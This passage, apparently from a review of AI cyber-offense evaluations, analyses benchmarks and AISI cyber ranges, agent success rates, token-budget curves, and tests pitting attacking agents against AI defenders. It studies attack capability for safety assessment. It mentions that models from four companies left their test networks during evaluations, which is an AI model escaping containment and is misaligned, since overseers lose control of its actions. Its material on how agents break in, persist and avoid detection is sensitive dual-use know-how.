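To get closer to actual break-ins, Rodriguez and colleagues added Mandiant's case data and a public list of significant incidents. From the combined data they chose seven typical attacks: phishing, malware, denial of service (overloading a system until it stops responding), intercepting traffic between two parties, exploiting a previously unknown vulnerability, and two kinds of attack on web applications. They preferred attacks that were frequent and harmful, and those where AI seemed likely to help, so the seven are not a representative sample of what intruders do.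 Most are ways of getting in, and denial of service doesn't require a foothold.

Next they looked for the stages of an attack that take a lot of time or money. AI can't save much on a stage that already takes almost none, but automating a stage that takes experts months could let many more people carry out the attack. They used Mandiant's data and also surveyed ten offensive security experts at Google about thirteen famous attacks, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage, the experts estimated how many working days and how much money a Google security specialist of median skill would need to repeat it without AI. Each expert reviewed two attacks, so seven attacks had two reviewers and six had one. A second expert commented on the single reviews.

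Rodriguez and colleagues called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of an attack's total resources. Weaponisation, which means preparing the malicious software, was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks and took 36% of resources on average. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven and took 19%. Installation and command-and-control, the stages that set up lasting access, took only 3% and 6%.

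The Google survey's results look hard to reconcile with the 2016 SmokeScreen study that Missotten and colleagues cite, in which intruders spent about 80% of their operating time on lateral movement. The Cyber Kill Chain has no separate stage for lateral movement, but even if all of it fell within installation, command and control, and actions on objectives, those three stages together took only 27% of the resources in the survey.

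The results probably differ because the studies measured different things. The Google experts estimated the cost of preparation, which was enormous for an attack like Stuxnet, while SmokeScreen's figure covers the operation itself. An intruder who mostly waits can also stay for many days while doing little work. Thirteen famous attacks are also a poor guide to ordinary ones, and a single case can change the averages a lot. The actions-on-objectives stage cost $525,000 on average in the attacks where it was a bottleneck, but $16,500 when SolarWinds is excluded.

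Rodriguez and colleagues tested an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 unpublished capture-the-flag challenges from the company Pattern Labs. Some required the model to exploit a vulnerability, others to avoid detection, and others to reach a goal in a simulated network. With a limit of 30 commands per challenge, the model solved 11 of the 50. That version dates from December 2024, so the scores are weak evidence of what current models can do.

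The model solved 40% of the operational security challenges, which cover avoiding discovery and adapting, but only 6.25% of the vulnerability exploitation challenges. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude from these results that the model could be moderately effective at helping attackers maintain access undetected.

That is a strong conclusion to draw from so few challenges. The four percentages reported by skill are consistent with six of 15 challenges solved for operational security, three of 10 for malware, one of nine for reconnaissance and one of 16 for exploitation, which add up to the 11 of 50 solved overall. With two fewer successes, the operational security score would have been 27%. A challenge also counted as solved as soon as the flag appeared, so the score doesn't show whether the model could have regained access after losing it.

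Rodriguez and colleagues make a better-supported claim about existing evaluations, which they say concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook evasion, hiding malicious code, and persistence. They also want more attention to reconnaissance and long-term attacks.

### How much of an attack the benchmarks cover

Missotten and colleagues checked this kind of complaint against six benchmarks by calculating the share of each benchmark's tasks that fell under each MITRE tactic. Five of the benchmarks came with descriptions they could match to MITRE's categories. For MHBench, which has ten networks of 25 to 50 machines, they did the matching themselves from the published description.

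| Benchmark | Share of tasks under Persistence | Share of tasks under Lateral Movement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MHBench | 0% | 11% |
| AutoAttacker | 11% | 6% |
| GoAD | 0% | 10% |
| 3CB | 7% | 7% |
| NYU-CTF-Bench | 11% | 0% |
| AI-Pentest-Benchmark | 0% | 0% |

Only AutoAttacker and 3CB cover both tactics, and three of the six have no Persistence tasks. In AI-Pentest-Benchmark, 47% of the tasks are reconnaissance. MHBench, which Missotten and colleagues consider the strongest in concept, gives an agent many machines to move between but doesn't test whether it can keep access to them.

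Even the non-zero entries may overstate the coverage. 3CB has about one target machine per scenario, so its lateral movement tasks can hardly involve moving through a network. Missotten and colleagues suspect that the Persistence label in NYU-CTF-Bench describes how a puzzle works more than anything an intruder would do in a company. They argue that a test of persistence should also give the agent somewhere to go next, because intruders keep access in order to use it.

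The 11% for lateral movement in MHBench can't be compared directly with the 31% to 39% in Mandiant's cases, so the gap doesn't show that the benchmark has too little of it. The benchmark figures divide up a set of tasks and add up to about 100%, whereas one intrusion can count towards many techniques. A benchmark could require lateral movement in every scenario and still have a low share, because each scenario also has many other steps. The zeros are more informative, because they mean the benchmark doesn't cover a technique at all, whichever unit is used.

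### Agents told to imitate named groups

Researchers can also give the human record to the agent. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) told agents to behave like five state-linked groups: three Russian, one Chinese and one North Korean. They based each agent's instructions on MITRE's page about the group, including its aims and preferred techniques. The attacking model was always Claude Opus 4.6.

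Each imitation attacked two simulated networks, one modelled on a company and the other on two organisations in a military scenario. A defending agent had half an hour to prepare before the attacker arrived. With five groups, two networks and two defending models, there were 20 runs, and the attacker had about five and a half hours in each.

Balassone and colleagues report that all 20 attackers began with the same three techniques: scanning for machines, checking which services they offered, and guessing passwords. The groups differed only later, and only in the company network, where the attackers got further. Even there, the attackers in eight of ten runs used passwords that nobody had changed to take over the defenders' management software, a step that none of the group descriptions had mentioned.

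Still, the paper presents the imitations as good enough to pass for the real groups. Its evidence is that 55% to 80% of the techniques the agents used in the company network appear on the official page of the group they were imitating. For example, the agents imitating the Russian group APT29 used 41 techniques, 33 of which are on its page.

That is a weak test of imitation because the pages are long and list many techniques that almost every intruder uses. An agent not told to imitate anyone might also score well. A better test would check whether the APT29 agents matched APT29's page more closely than the other four pages. The agents also used only 4% to 34% of the documented techniques that were possible in these networks. Balassone and colleagues write that the attacks were hard to tell apart because they were "too generic".

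The convergence itself is more convincing. All the agents had the same model, the same tools and little knowledge of the network at the start, so it makes sense that they began the same way. But the design can't separate the model's influence from the tools', and human teams might also converge if they started from the same place with the same equipment. A partial repeat with different agent software and another network reproduced the distinctive techniques of two of the five groups.

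The agents also made little effort to hide in the usual ways. Balassone and colleagues say the agents never disguised traffic, used encrypted control channels or covered their tracks, although the paper's table lists a technique from MITRE's "indicator removal" category for one run. Human intruders removed traces in 24.8% of Mandiant's cases.

The number of techniques agents used depended heavily on the network. They used 16 to 41 in the company network, where every attack spread, but only 3 to 24 in the military network, where barriers between its parts mostly kept them out. An agent stuck at the edge of a network can't show how it would maintain access, so comparing its techniques with Mandiant's table would reflect the network more than the agent's abilities.

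### From technique frequencies to a score

As far as published work shows, no public benchmark scores agents directly against human dwell times or technique frequencies. Rodriguez and colleagues come close with a benchmark that assigns weights to techniques based on how common they are in real attacks. They also propose a score for how much a model reduces an attacker's costs, which they compare to measuring inflation by the price of a typical basket of goods. But they report only plain solve rates and a chart of the stages where costs might fall.

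Estimating risk from technique frequencies takes more than weighting test scores by them. Suppose an agent passes 90% of tests on breaking in through a public website and 10% of tests on logging in to a second machine. The plain average is 50%, and weighting the two scores by the techniques' shares of Mandiant's cases, 27.7% and 30.6%, only lowers it to 48%.

If the agent needs both steps to reach the payroll records, and success at one doesn't affect success at the other, it will complete both only 9% of the time. A risk model would have to account for which steps depend on each other, and a table of technique frequencies doesn't contain that information. A common technique also isn't necessarily difficult. Running a script is the most frequent technique in Mandiant's cases, but any agent that can issue commands can do it.

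A score based on dwell time would need a much longer test. The attackers in the imitation study had less than six hours, while half of the espionage cases Mandiant investigated lasted 122 days or more.

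## Agents in simulated networks without live defenders

Published tests of agents last hours rather than months. Some are single tasks, which testers rank by how long a human expert would need. Others put the agent in a simulated network and measure how far it gets. In the tests below, nobody tries to remove the agent, so the results show what it can do when left alone.

### Time horizons on short tasks

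A time horizon is the length of task, in human expert time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates time horizons for hacking from a large set of self-contained tasks, in which a model must find a weakness in a system and exploit it. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It ran each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and used the success rates to estimate the length of task the model would complete 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes of human expert time, though the model's own running time could be shorter or longer.

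To track progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025 it estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. At the first rate, the horizon grows about 2.8-fold in a year, and at the second almost sixfold. Leaving out any one model keeps the later estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That estimate is close to the 4.2 months that AISI derives from work by METR, a research non-profit, on general software tasks.

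Two models then far exceeded both trends. At the faster rate, the horizon would have grown from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to about 45 minutes by April 2026. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of the tasks that take people eight hours or more, on every attempt within the token limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, and the sixth every time once AISI lifted the limit.

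These results are also why the measure no longer separates the best models. Suppose a model solves every one-hour task, 90% of four-hour tasks and 70% of eight-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 80% at around six hours, so that is its horizon. The longest task in AISI's set takes 12 hours. If a model solves every task, its success rate never drops to 80%, and its true horizon could be 15 hours or 150. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a horizon. It keeps the limit so that it can compare old and new models, and accepts that this understates what the new ones can do. The top of the scale is also uncertain because it rests on only six tasks, and few people have been timed on them.

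Other collections of short tasks also make large differences between models look small. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an evaluation of an OpenAI model by the security company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on individual network attack tasks and the older GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94%. But on the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run that finished and GPT-5.6 Sol in none.

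### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber ranges give agents longer tasks. In The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network, the agent must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, which would take a human an estimated 20 hours. The designers left a weak route through the network for the agent to find. The agent can use up to 100 million tokens, 40 times the limit in the time-horizon tests.

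In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. AISI reports that it completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. A later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs, and GPT-5.5 finished 3 of 10. AISI points out that the later version was the same model, so abilities can change noticeably between one release and the next.

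The second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The first version of Mythos Preview failed it, but the agent got stuck in the part of the range that resembles an ordinary office network, so AISI could not conclude much about industrial systems. The later version was the first model to finish the range, completing it in 3 of 10 runs.

The average number of steps completed is more informative than the number of finished runs because it counts partial progress. But different sets of runs can produce the same average. A model that always stops after step 16 has probably met one obstacle it can't get past. A model that completes all 32 steps in half its runs and fails immediately in the other half also averages 16, but its problem is reliability. For the first version of Mythos Preview, the average of 22 includes three runs that reached step 32, so the other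 seven must have averaged just under 18.

The steps also take different amounts of work. Twenty hours over 32 steps averages about 38 minutes each, but one step might take an expert five minutes and another three hours. Going from 16 steps to 22 could therefore be a small advance or a large one, depending on the steps involved.

### MHBench and the Incalmo system

How far an agent gets also depends on the software around the model. MHBench, the benchmark with many machines and no Persistence tasks, had ten networks in the version that Missotten and colleagues examined. In *Incalmo* (2025), Singer, Lucas and colleagues later expanded it to 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines.

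In the Incalmo attack system, an AI model makes broad decisions, such as exploring part of the network or moving to a particular machine, and separate programs work out the details and carry them out. Other components keep track of what the agent has learned and which machines and passwords it has acquired. With this help, the system reached important data or machines in 37 of the 40 simulated networks. Earlier attack systems, also built on leading models, did so in only 3.

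A low score in a simulated network may therefore be due more to the software than to the model. Incalmo's high score is also weaker evidence of perseverance, because its prebuilt programs for each kind of task prevent many of the failures from which a model would otherwise have to recover. Another component stores every password, so the model doesn't have to remember them.

### Zero Energy

Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range so far, has no deliberately planted attack route. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) says the range is meant to test whether a model can find and exploit a way through a corporate network whose security has been reviewed by experts. The range took five months to build, and AISI expected it to stay difficult for some time.

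*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated network that imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The network has three separate account systems, for the offices, network management and research. Administrators use a dedicated computer, and internal traffic is signed or encrypted. Protective software runs automatically on the machines, but no person or AI system responds to what it finds. The agent starts on its own machine with no passwords for the network. It is given only a goal, which is to gain administrative control of the research systems.

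AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports the first tests. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, although it might have done better with more time, more tokens or different instructions, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

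Both Astra models always succeeded, so they differ only in speed and cost. Zorz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Headlines such as Constantin's (2026) *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* refer to the fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 29 times as many tokens as the time-horizon tests allow, so the model would probably have failed under that limit.

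AISI observed the models going beyond known methods by forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools. No model had done this in AISI's earlier ranges. This is the best evidence of perseverance from any of these networks, because dropping a hypothesis that fails a test and forming another is a change of approach. However, AISI describes the behavior only in general terms and does not report how often the agents reached dead ends or what they did next.

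AISI also misconfigured the network, which let the models reach protected internal systems directly when they should first have had to break into the outward-facing machines. The models still had no passwords, but Thesis9 reports AISI's view that they effectively started with a foothold. Zero Energy is therefore good evidence of what these models can do after gaining a foothold, but much weaker evidence that they could have gained one. Because the error was present in every run, the number of successes doesn't help show whether they could have. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

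The models also ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, meaning the training and filters that make the public versions refuse or limit help with hacking. Removing these makes sense when testing what a model is able to do, but the results don't show what an ordinary customer could get GPT-6.2 Astra to do.

The simulated network also differed from a well-run company's in other ways. Zorz reports that AISI switched off a Windows feature that isolates stored passwords, because it didn't work well on simulated machines, and that the software updates dated from before September 2026. The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. The missing updates and password protection made the attack easier, but the lack of users and old equipment may have made it harder, because attackers often get into real companies through them.

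These gaps may explain Irregular's more cautious conclusion that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". Zero Energy was much better protected than The Last Ones, but it was not fully hardened.

As in a CTF, the agents in Zero Energy never had to keep their access against someone trying to end it.

### What ten or twelve runs can show

An agent that finishes 3 of 10 runs doesn't necessarily have a 30% chance of finishing. Its true rate could be a good deal lower or higher, just as a fair coin can land heads three times in ten. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. These intervals come from the standard exact method for counts of successes:

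| Range | Model | Finished runs | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

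The increase from 3 to 6 finished runs could be due to chance. If both versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, nine successes in 20 runs would be split at least this unevenly between them more than a third of the time. The evidence for a real improvement is stronger when Cooling Tower is included, because the later version finished it three times and the first version never did.

Twelve successes out of 12 are much more informative, but they don't show that GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds. An agent that failed one run in ten would have a 28% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. GPT-6 Astra's result is still strong if we count the interrupted run as a failure, because the interval for 11 successes out of 12 starts at 62%, far above any success rate we would infer from GPT-5.6 Sol's record.

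These intervals cover only random variation between repeated runs on one network, not how the agent's performance would change on a different network. For estimating that change, the 12 runs on Zero Energy count as a single case. MHBench is more informative because its 40 networks show how much results vary from one network to another. Scores can also be too high if agents take forbidden shortcuts such as leaving the test network, because a grader that checks only the final result would count such a run as a success. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies left their test networks during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

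### Retries over 32 steps

Even a small error rate can make a long attack likely to fail. If an agent has a 95% chance of completing each step, one failure ends the run, and the steps are independent, its chance of completing all 32 steps is 0.95^32, or about 19%.

If the agent can retry each failed step once, with the same 95% chance of success, it fails a step only when both attempts fail, which happens 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. The chance of completing each step rises to 99.75%, and the chance of completing all 32 rises from about 19% to about 92%.

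That result depends on the second attempt being independent of the first. If every failure has a cause that persists across attempts, such as a mistaken belief about which machine holds the records, every retry fails too, and the chance of finishing stays at 19% however many times the agent tries.

Real failures are probably a mixture of bad luck, which a second attempt can fix, and obstacles that the agent's approach can never overcome. If each accounts for half of the 5%, one retry per step raises the chance of finishing from 19% to about 44%. Unlimited retries would leave it at about 44%, because repetition can't fix almost any of the remaining failures. To do better, the agent would have to change its approach, so a count of attempts is a poor measure of perseverance.

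The same arithmetic can also estimate the success rate per step from the share of runs finished. If all the steps in The Last Ones were equally hard, an agent would need to complete each step about 96.3% of the time to finish 30% of runs, and about 98.4% of the time to finish 60%. These rates include any recoveries, since a step counts as completed however many attempts it took. The difference between the two versions of Mythos Preview could therefore come from failing less often, recovering more often, or both.

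The steps are probably not equally hard, however. An agent with a 96.3% chance of success at every step would complete about 18 steps on average, but the first version of Mythos Preview completed 22. Its unfinished runs got further than equal steps would predict, which a few difficult steps later in the network could explain. Ten runs are too few to be sure. If there are such steps, what the agent did at them matters most for measuring perseverance, and an average over all 32 steps hides it.

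### Progress as the token budget grows

AISI also plots the average number of steps a model has completed against the number of tokens it has used. According to The Decoder, the curves for older models such as GPT-4o on The Last Ones flatten out early, while those for the newest models climb steeply after the first million tokens.

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, studied such curves on seven benchmarks, including The Last Ones and a set of 71 CTFs. To decide whether a model was still improving when it reached the token limit, they compared its score at the limit with its score at half the limit:

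growth at the limit = (score at the limit − score at half the limit) ÷ log₁₀ 2

Dividing the gain from doubling the token budget by 0.3, roughly the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives the gain per tenfold increase. For example, a model that completes 60% of the steps after 50 million tokens and 63% after 100 million gains about 10 percentage points per tenfold increase. McFadyen and colleagues treat any gain below 1 point per tenfold increase as a plateau.

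On the CTFs, all ten models were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of the five, levelled off, apparently because it had reached the limit of its ability. The later version of Mythos Preview, the newest, levelled off at a high score short of full completion.

The Mythos Preview result is surprising because AISI had found the first version still making progress at 100 million tokens. The later version plateaued, meaning it gained less than a tenth of a step on average from its second 50 million tokens. Finished runs could not gain any more steps, so the unfinished runs must have been almost completely stuck. The curve would look the same whether the agent was trying new approaches that all failed, repeating an old one, or doing very little.

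A rising curve is also ambiguous, because an agent can produce one by persevering or just by working slowly. One agent might complete a step every three million tokens without ever failing, so that its curve rises steadily until it finishes after 96 million. Another might complete 20 steps with its first 20 million tokens, spend the next 50 million on four approaches that fail, then find a fifth that works and finish quickly. Both curves would still be rising near the end, but only the second agent would have shown any perseverance.

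The second agent's curve has a long flat stretch followed by a rise. In a single run, that shape is reasonable evidence that the agent recovered after getting stuck. Averaging across runs tends to hide it because the agent gets stuck at different points in different runs, so the average can rise smoothly even if every run contains long stops. A search for perseverance should therefore start with the individual runs, then use the transcripts to check whether the agent changed its approach during the flat stretches.

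An average can also shift because the set of runs changes. AISI ran Sonnet 4.5 and two other older models 15 times up to 10 million tokens, but five times up to 100 million. If the five longer runs happened to go better or worse than the rest, the average would shift at 10 million tokens without any change in the agent.

Still, a model whose average keeps rising up to 100 million tokens meets a minimum requirement for perseverance, because it keeps making progress after a great deal of text, which GPT-4o could not do. The curves can show that a model lacks perseverance more reliably than they can show that it has it.

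Experiments on other subjects offer more direct evidence that models can correct some of their failures when given another attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on five benchmarks in mathematics, medicine, software and general expert knowledge. On TerminalBench, which consists of practical command-line tasks and is the closest of the five to hacking, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 10.4 percentage points on average.

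After each submission, however, the models received a standard message inviting them to refine their answer or try a substantially different approach. The cyber runs followed a very similar procedure, in which the agent learned whether it had completed the task. If those runs included a similar message, some of the agent's persistence came from the test software. That matters for judging the model, but it matters little for judging the danger of the whole system, because an attacker could easily write such a message too.

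The software in these experiments also replaced older parts of the agent's record with a summary whenever the record grew too long. Without that, an agent could not use tens of millions of tokens. But the agent is more likely to repeat a failed attempt if the summary leaves it out.

Newer models can also progress faster for reasons that have little to do with recovering from failures. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models solved more of the CTF tasks, more consistently and with fewer tokens. An agent with those advantages would get further in a range even if it were no better at recovering from a failure, because it would fail less often.

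### Twenty hours of work and fourteen days of dwell time

The Last Ones represents 20 hours of human work, and the median dwell time in Mandiant's cases was 14 calendar days, or 336 hours. Because working time and calendar time are different measures, the ratio of almost 17 between them does not show that a typical intruder has time to do the whole job 17 times before anyone notices, or that agents need to work 17 times longer to match people.

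The same 20 hours of work can take different amounts of calendar time. An intruder who works without a break finishes the next day, one who works two hours every evening needs ten days, and a team of four that can divide the work evenly finishes in five hours.

Dwell time, by contrast, runs until the defenders notice the intrusion. If the first intruder finishes in a day and the victim finds the traces two weeks later, the dwell time is 14 days, although the intruder worked for 20 hours. If a defender catches the evening worker on the third night, the dwell time is about three days, although the intruder worked for at most six hours. To convert one measure into the other, researchers would need the number of hours intruders worked during each recorded stay, which dwell-time statistics don't include.

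An agent's running time is a third measure of time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours on Zero Energy is elapsed time, including any time the agent spent waiting for commands to finish. It can't be converted into human working hours unless somebody times people on the same network. Thesis9 notes that AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, not attacking it, though some news coverage compared those months with the fastest run, which took five hours.

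Although 15.4 hours is much less than 14 days, that also does not mean an agent needing 15.4 hours would usually finish before a defender noticed. The 14-day figure comes from intruders who often had reason to move quietly. An agent that works without pause and faces no penalty for setting off alarms might attract attention in its first hour.

The agent's running time of 15.4 hours can be compared only loosely with the times of human intruders. In Sophos's cases, the median intruder took 3.4 hours to reach the server that manages a company's accounts. The agents in Zero Energy had to take control of a similar system, which is harder than reaching it, and many of Sophos's victims were probably less well protected than Zero Energy. The difference in times therefore doesn't show that people are faster.

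## Agents facing detection tools and defenders

To score dwell time, a test needs the defensive tools, active defenders and alert penalties that AISI's ranges have lacked. Tools produce alerts, so a tester can time the first one. Defenders can respond to an alert by removing the agent, so a tester can see whether it gets back in. Penalties give the agent a reason to avoid triggering alerts. Zero Energy had defensive tools but no active defenders or alert penalties.

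### What a test has to record

Suppose an agent gains its first foothold at 9:00 and soon creates a spare account. The security software raises an alert at 9:20, which sits in a queue until an analyst reads it at 11:00. The analyst recognises the intrusion and isolates the machine at 11:10. The agent uses the spare account to log in to another machine at 11:40 and is still there when the test ends at 15:00.

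| Measure | From | To | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time to first alert | 9:00 | 9:20 | 20 minutes |
| Dwell time | 9:00 | 11:00 | 2 hours |
| Time from detection to containment | 11:00 | 11:10 | 10 minutes |
| Time to regain access | 11:10 | 11:40 | 30 minutes |
| Access after the response | 11:40 | 15:00 | At least 3 hours 20 minutes |

The test needs a log of the alerts, a log of what the defender did, and regular checks on which machines the agent still controls. With only the first alert to go on, a tester would conclude that the software caught the agent in 20 minutes, and with only the final result, that nobody could remove it. The test also needs the agent's own record of its actions, because the 9:20 alert might have been a false alarm about something else. The time between the alert and the analyst's reaction also matters. At one of the two organisations CISA attacked,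 the staff never acted on the alerts the software raised.

Judging stealth from the transcript takes fewer resources. *StealthBench* (Dawson and Wood, 2026) had a panel of three language models read records of agents' attacks and decide by majority vote whether the agent had avoided revealing itself. No tested model both completed the task and stayed discreet more than 54% of the time. The paper also counts "reckless" solves separately, where the agent succeeded but revealed itself. This is useful because a plain success rate doesn't distinguish a quiet theft from a very loud one.

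The panel of three models judges how the agent behaved, with no defender trying to catch it. A burst of scanning that all three models rate as reckless could go unnoticed among thousands of false alarms, and a discreet login could happen to trigger a detection rule. The method also produces no times, so it can't be used to calculate dwell time.

### AgentCyberRange

*AgentCyberRange*, a public benchmark from Fudan University, puts some defences into the network. Its post-exploitation part has 156 internal machines across eight ranges, each divided into three to seven separate subnetworks. Only 43 of the machines lie on an intended attack path. The other 113 are decoys or supporting services, and an agent can waste a lot of time on them.

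The researchers tested six systems, each a model paired with agent software. An agent had up to 500 steps and two hours per range, and each system made three attempts. At the lowest level of hints, the agent received only the address of the way in. The second level added a map of the network, and the third added specific weaknesses and other pointers. These are the average scores over the three attempts:

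| System | Address only | With network map | With map and weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 31.7% | 32.5% | 46.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 15.0% | 10.6% | 30.1% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max in Qwen Code | 13.0% | 13.0% | 17.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in Claude Code | 12.2% | 10.6% | 16.2% |
| GLM-5.1 in Claude Code | 11.4% | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| Kimi 2.6 in Kimi Code | 5.7% | 6.5% | 13.0% |

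The percentages are consistent with 41 scored targets, which would mean GPT-5.5 scored 13 without hints and 19 with the most hints. The map hardly helped any of the agents. They still had to work out which machines to attack and how to move between them, and they often spent too long on machines with no weakness.

Results also varied a lot between attempts. With the most hints, GPT-5.5 reached 68.3% of the targets in at least one of its three attempts, but 46.3% in an average attempt. Claude Opus 4.7's scores leave out 12 attempts that the model refused to continue for safety reasons. GPT-5.5 is older than the Astra models that solved Zero Energy, so the table probably understates what the best agents can do now.

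A separate part of the benchmark tests how well agents break in, using 110 vulnerabilities in 15 real web applications. GPT-5.5 again scored highest, at 16.1% without hints and 33.0% with the most hints.

The agent proves that it has taken over a machine by writing a small file there, in a protected folder if the task requires administrator rights. A program periodically checks the machines and counts each one where it finds the file. This is more reliable than trusting the agent's report, but it measures how many machines the agent took over, not how long it kept them. An agent that took ten machines and then lost them all could score the same as one that held all ten to the end. The instructions also tell agents that the score favours breadth and they should keep moving, which gives them little reason to secure their access to machines they have already taken.

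Of the eight ranges, only range 5 lists persistence, in MITRE's sense, among its techniques. Some of its machines restart periodically, so the agent has to set up a way back in. This tests whether the agent can keep its access, which is unusual among public benchmarks. But range 5 also involves five other kinds of technique, and the researchers report no separate score for keeping access. An agent could do badly there without getting far enough for a restart to matter.

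Four ranges, including range 5, list evading defences among their techniques. When antivirus software detected and removed an agent's foothold, the agent sometimes quickly restored a working one. This is some evidence of maintained access and perseverance, though the researchers don't say how often it happened.

Agents were much worse at avoiding detection. They repeatedly set off honeypots, decoy services meant to reveal intruders, and left warnings in the logs. Neither lowered their scores. The researchers also instructed them to "iterate aggressively", which may partly explain this behavior. An agent might behave differently if told that setting off one honeypot would end the run.

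In some ranges, an AI system also acted as a defender and reacted to events such as repeated failed logins. But the researchers did not run the same range both with and without this defender, so the results don't show how much difference the defender made.

### The same network with and without a defender

*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* makes that comparison. The attacker was always Claude Opus 4.6. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from Alias Robotics. Alias Robotics led the study, so it has an interest in how its model performs. Defenders could read logs, change passwords, add firewall rules and isolate machines.

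Two of the networks came from MHBench and had 6 and 30 machines. The attacker had an hour to collect flags on these networks, and the researchers tried three arrangements: one defender on a single machine, one on every machine, and one central defender controlling all the machines. The other two were the company and military networks that Balassone and colleagues later used in their imitation study. On those networks, the defender knew the whole layout and started half an hour before the attacker.

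| Network | Defender | Undefended result | Defended result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 machines | On one machine | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 |
| 6 machines | On every machine, or central | 6 of 6 flags | 0 of 6 |
| 30 machines | On one machine | 20 of 30 flags | 18 to 21 of 30 |
| 30 machines | On every machine, or central | 20 of 30 flags | 0 of 30 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 11 machines in 4.2 hours | 6 machines in 12.2 hours |
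| Company | alias2-mini | 11 machines in 4.2 hours | 11 machines in 4.8 hours |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None in 6.9 hours |
| Military | alias2-mini | 16 machines in about 48 hours | None in 4.7 hours |

The study's main claim is that defenders cut attackers' success *to* between 0 and 55%. The 55% seems to come from the company network, where the attacker took 6 machines instead of 11. Balassone and colleagues, several of whom worked on both studies, later wrote that defenders had reduced success *by* 0 to 55%, which can't be right because success fell by 100% in several set-ups. The original range also leaves out some results in the table. A single defender in the 30-machine network made almost no difference, and alias2-mini made none in the company network. The reductions therefore ranged from none to complete, depending on where the defender was and what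 it did.

Some of the complete successes are less impressive than they look. In the 30-machine network, the defenders stopped the attacker by making every server unreachable, which a real company could not do because its customers and staff need the servers. The test did not penalise the defenders for shutting down the business.

The military comparison is also uneven. The attacker's 48 undefended hours were spread over several sessions. In the first, which lasted just over four hours, it fully controlled only 3 machines. The defended runs lasted about five and seven hours, so a fair comparison is closer to 3 machines against none than 16 against none. When alias2-mini defended, it put its firewall rules on the wrong machine and never detected the attacker, which was stopped by the network's existing protections.

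The Opus 4.6 defender did better there, detecting the attacker after 32 minutes and shutting it out 16 minutes later. The attacker tried for the next six hours to find another way in and failed. In the company network, alias2-mini detected the attacker after about 20 minutes and Opus 4.6 only after about two hours. But alias2-mini changed no passwords and then accidentally locked itself out, while Opus 4.6 roughly tripled the time the attacker needed. The attacker took over the company's account system in both cases.

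The researchers ran each of these four defended set-ups once, though they say that judging agents this variable takes repeated runs. They told the attacker to be stealthy, but it made thousands of failed login attempts. They think this made the defenders look better at detection than they would be against a quiet intruder.

### Detection times in twenty runs

The 20 runs by Balassone and colleagues give a better idea of how detection times vary. Their defenders took between 8 minutes and two hours to notice the attacker, and in some runs they never did.

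All ten attackers got into the company network. Seven were detected, after 8, 21, 30, 35, 49, 120 and 121 minutes, and three were not. The median of the seven times is 35 minutes. The three undetected runs lasted longer than all the others, and including them raises the median to about 85 minutes.

These are still not quite dwell times, which start when an attacker gains access. Timing here started at the attacker's first observable action, which might be a scan from outside, so a defender could detect an attacker who had never gained access. In the military network, most attackers never controlled a machine, but their times were measured anyway.

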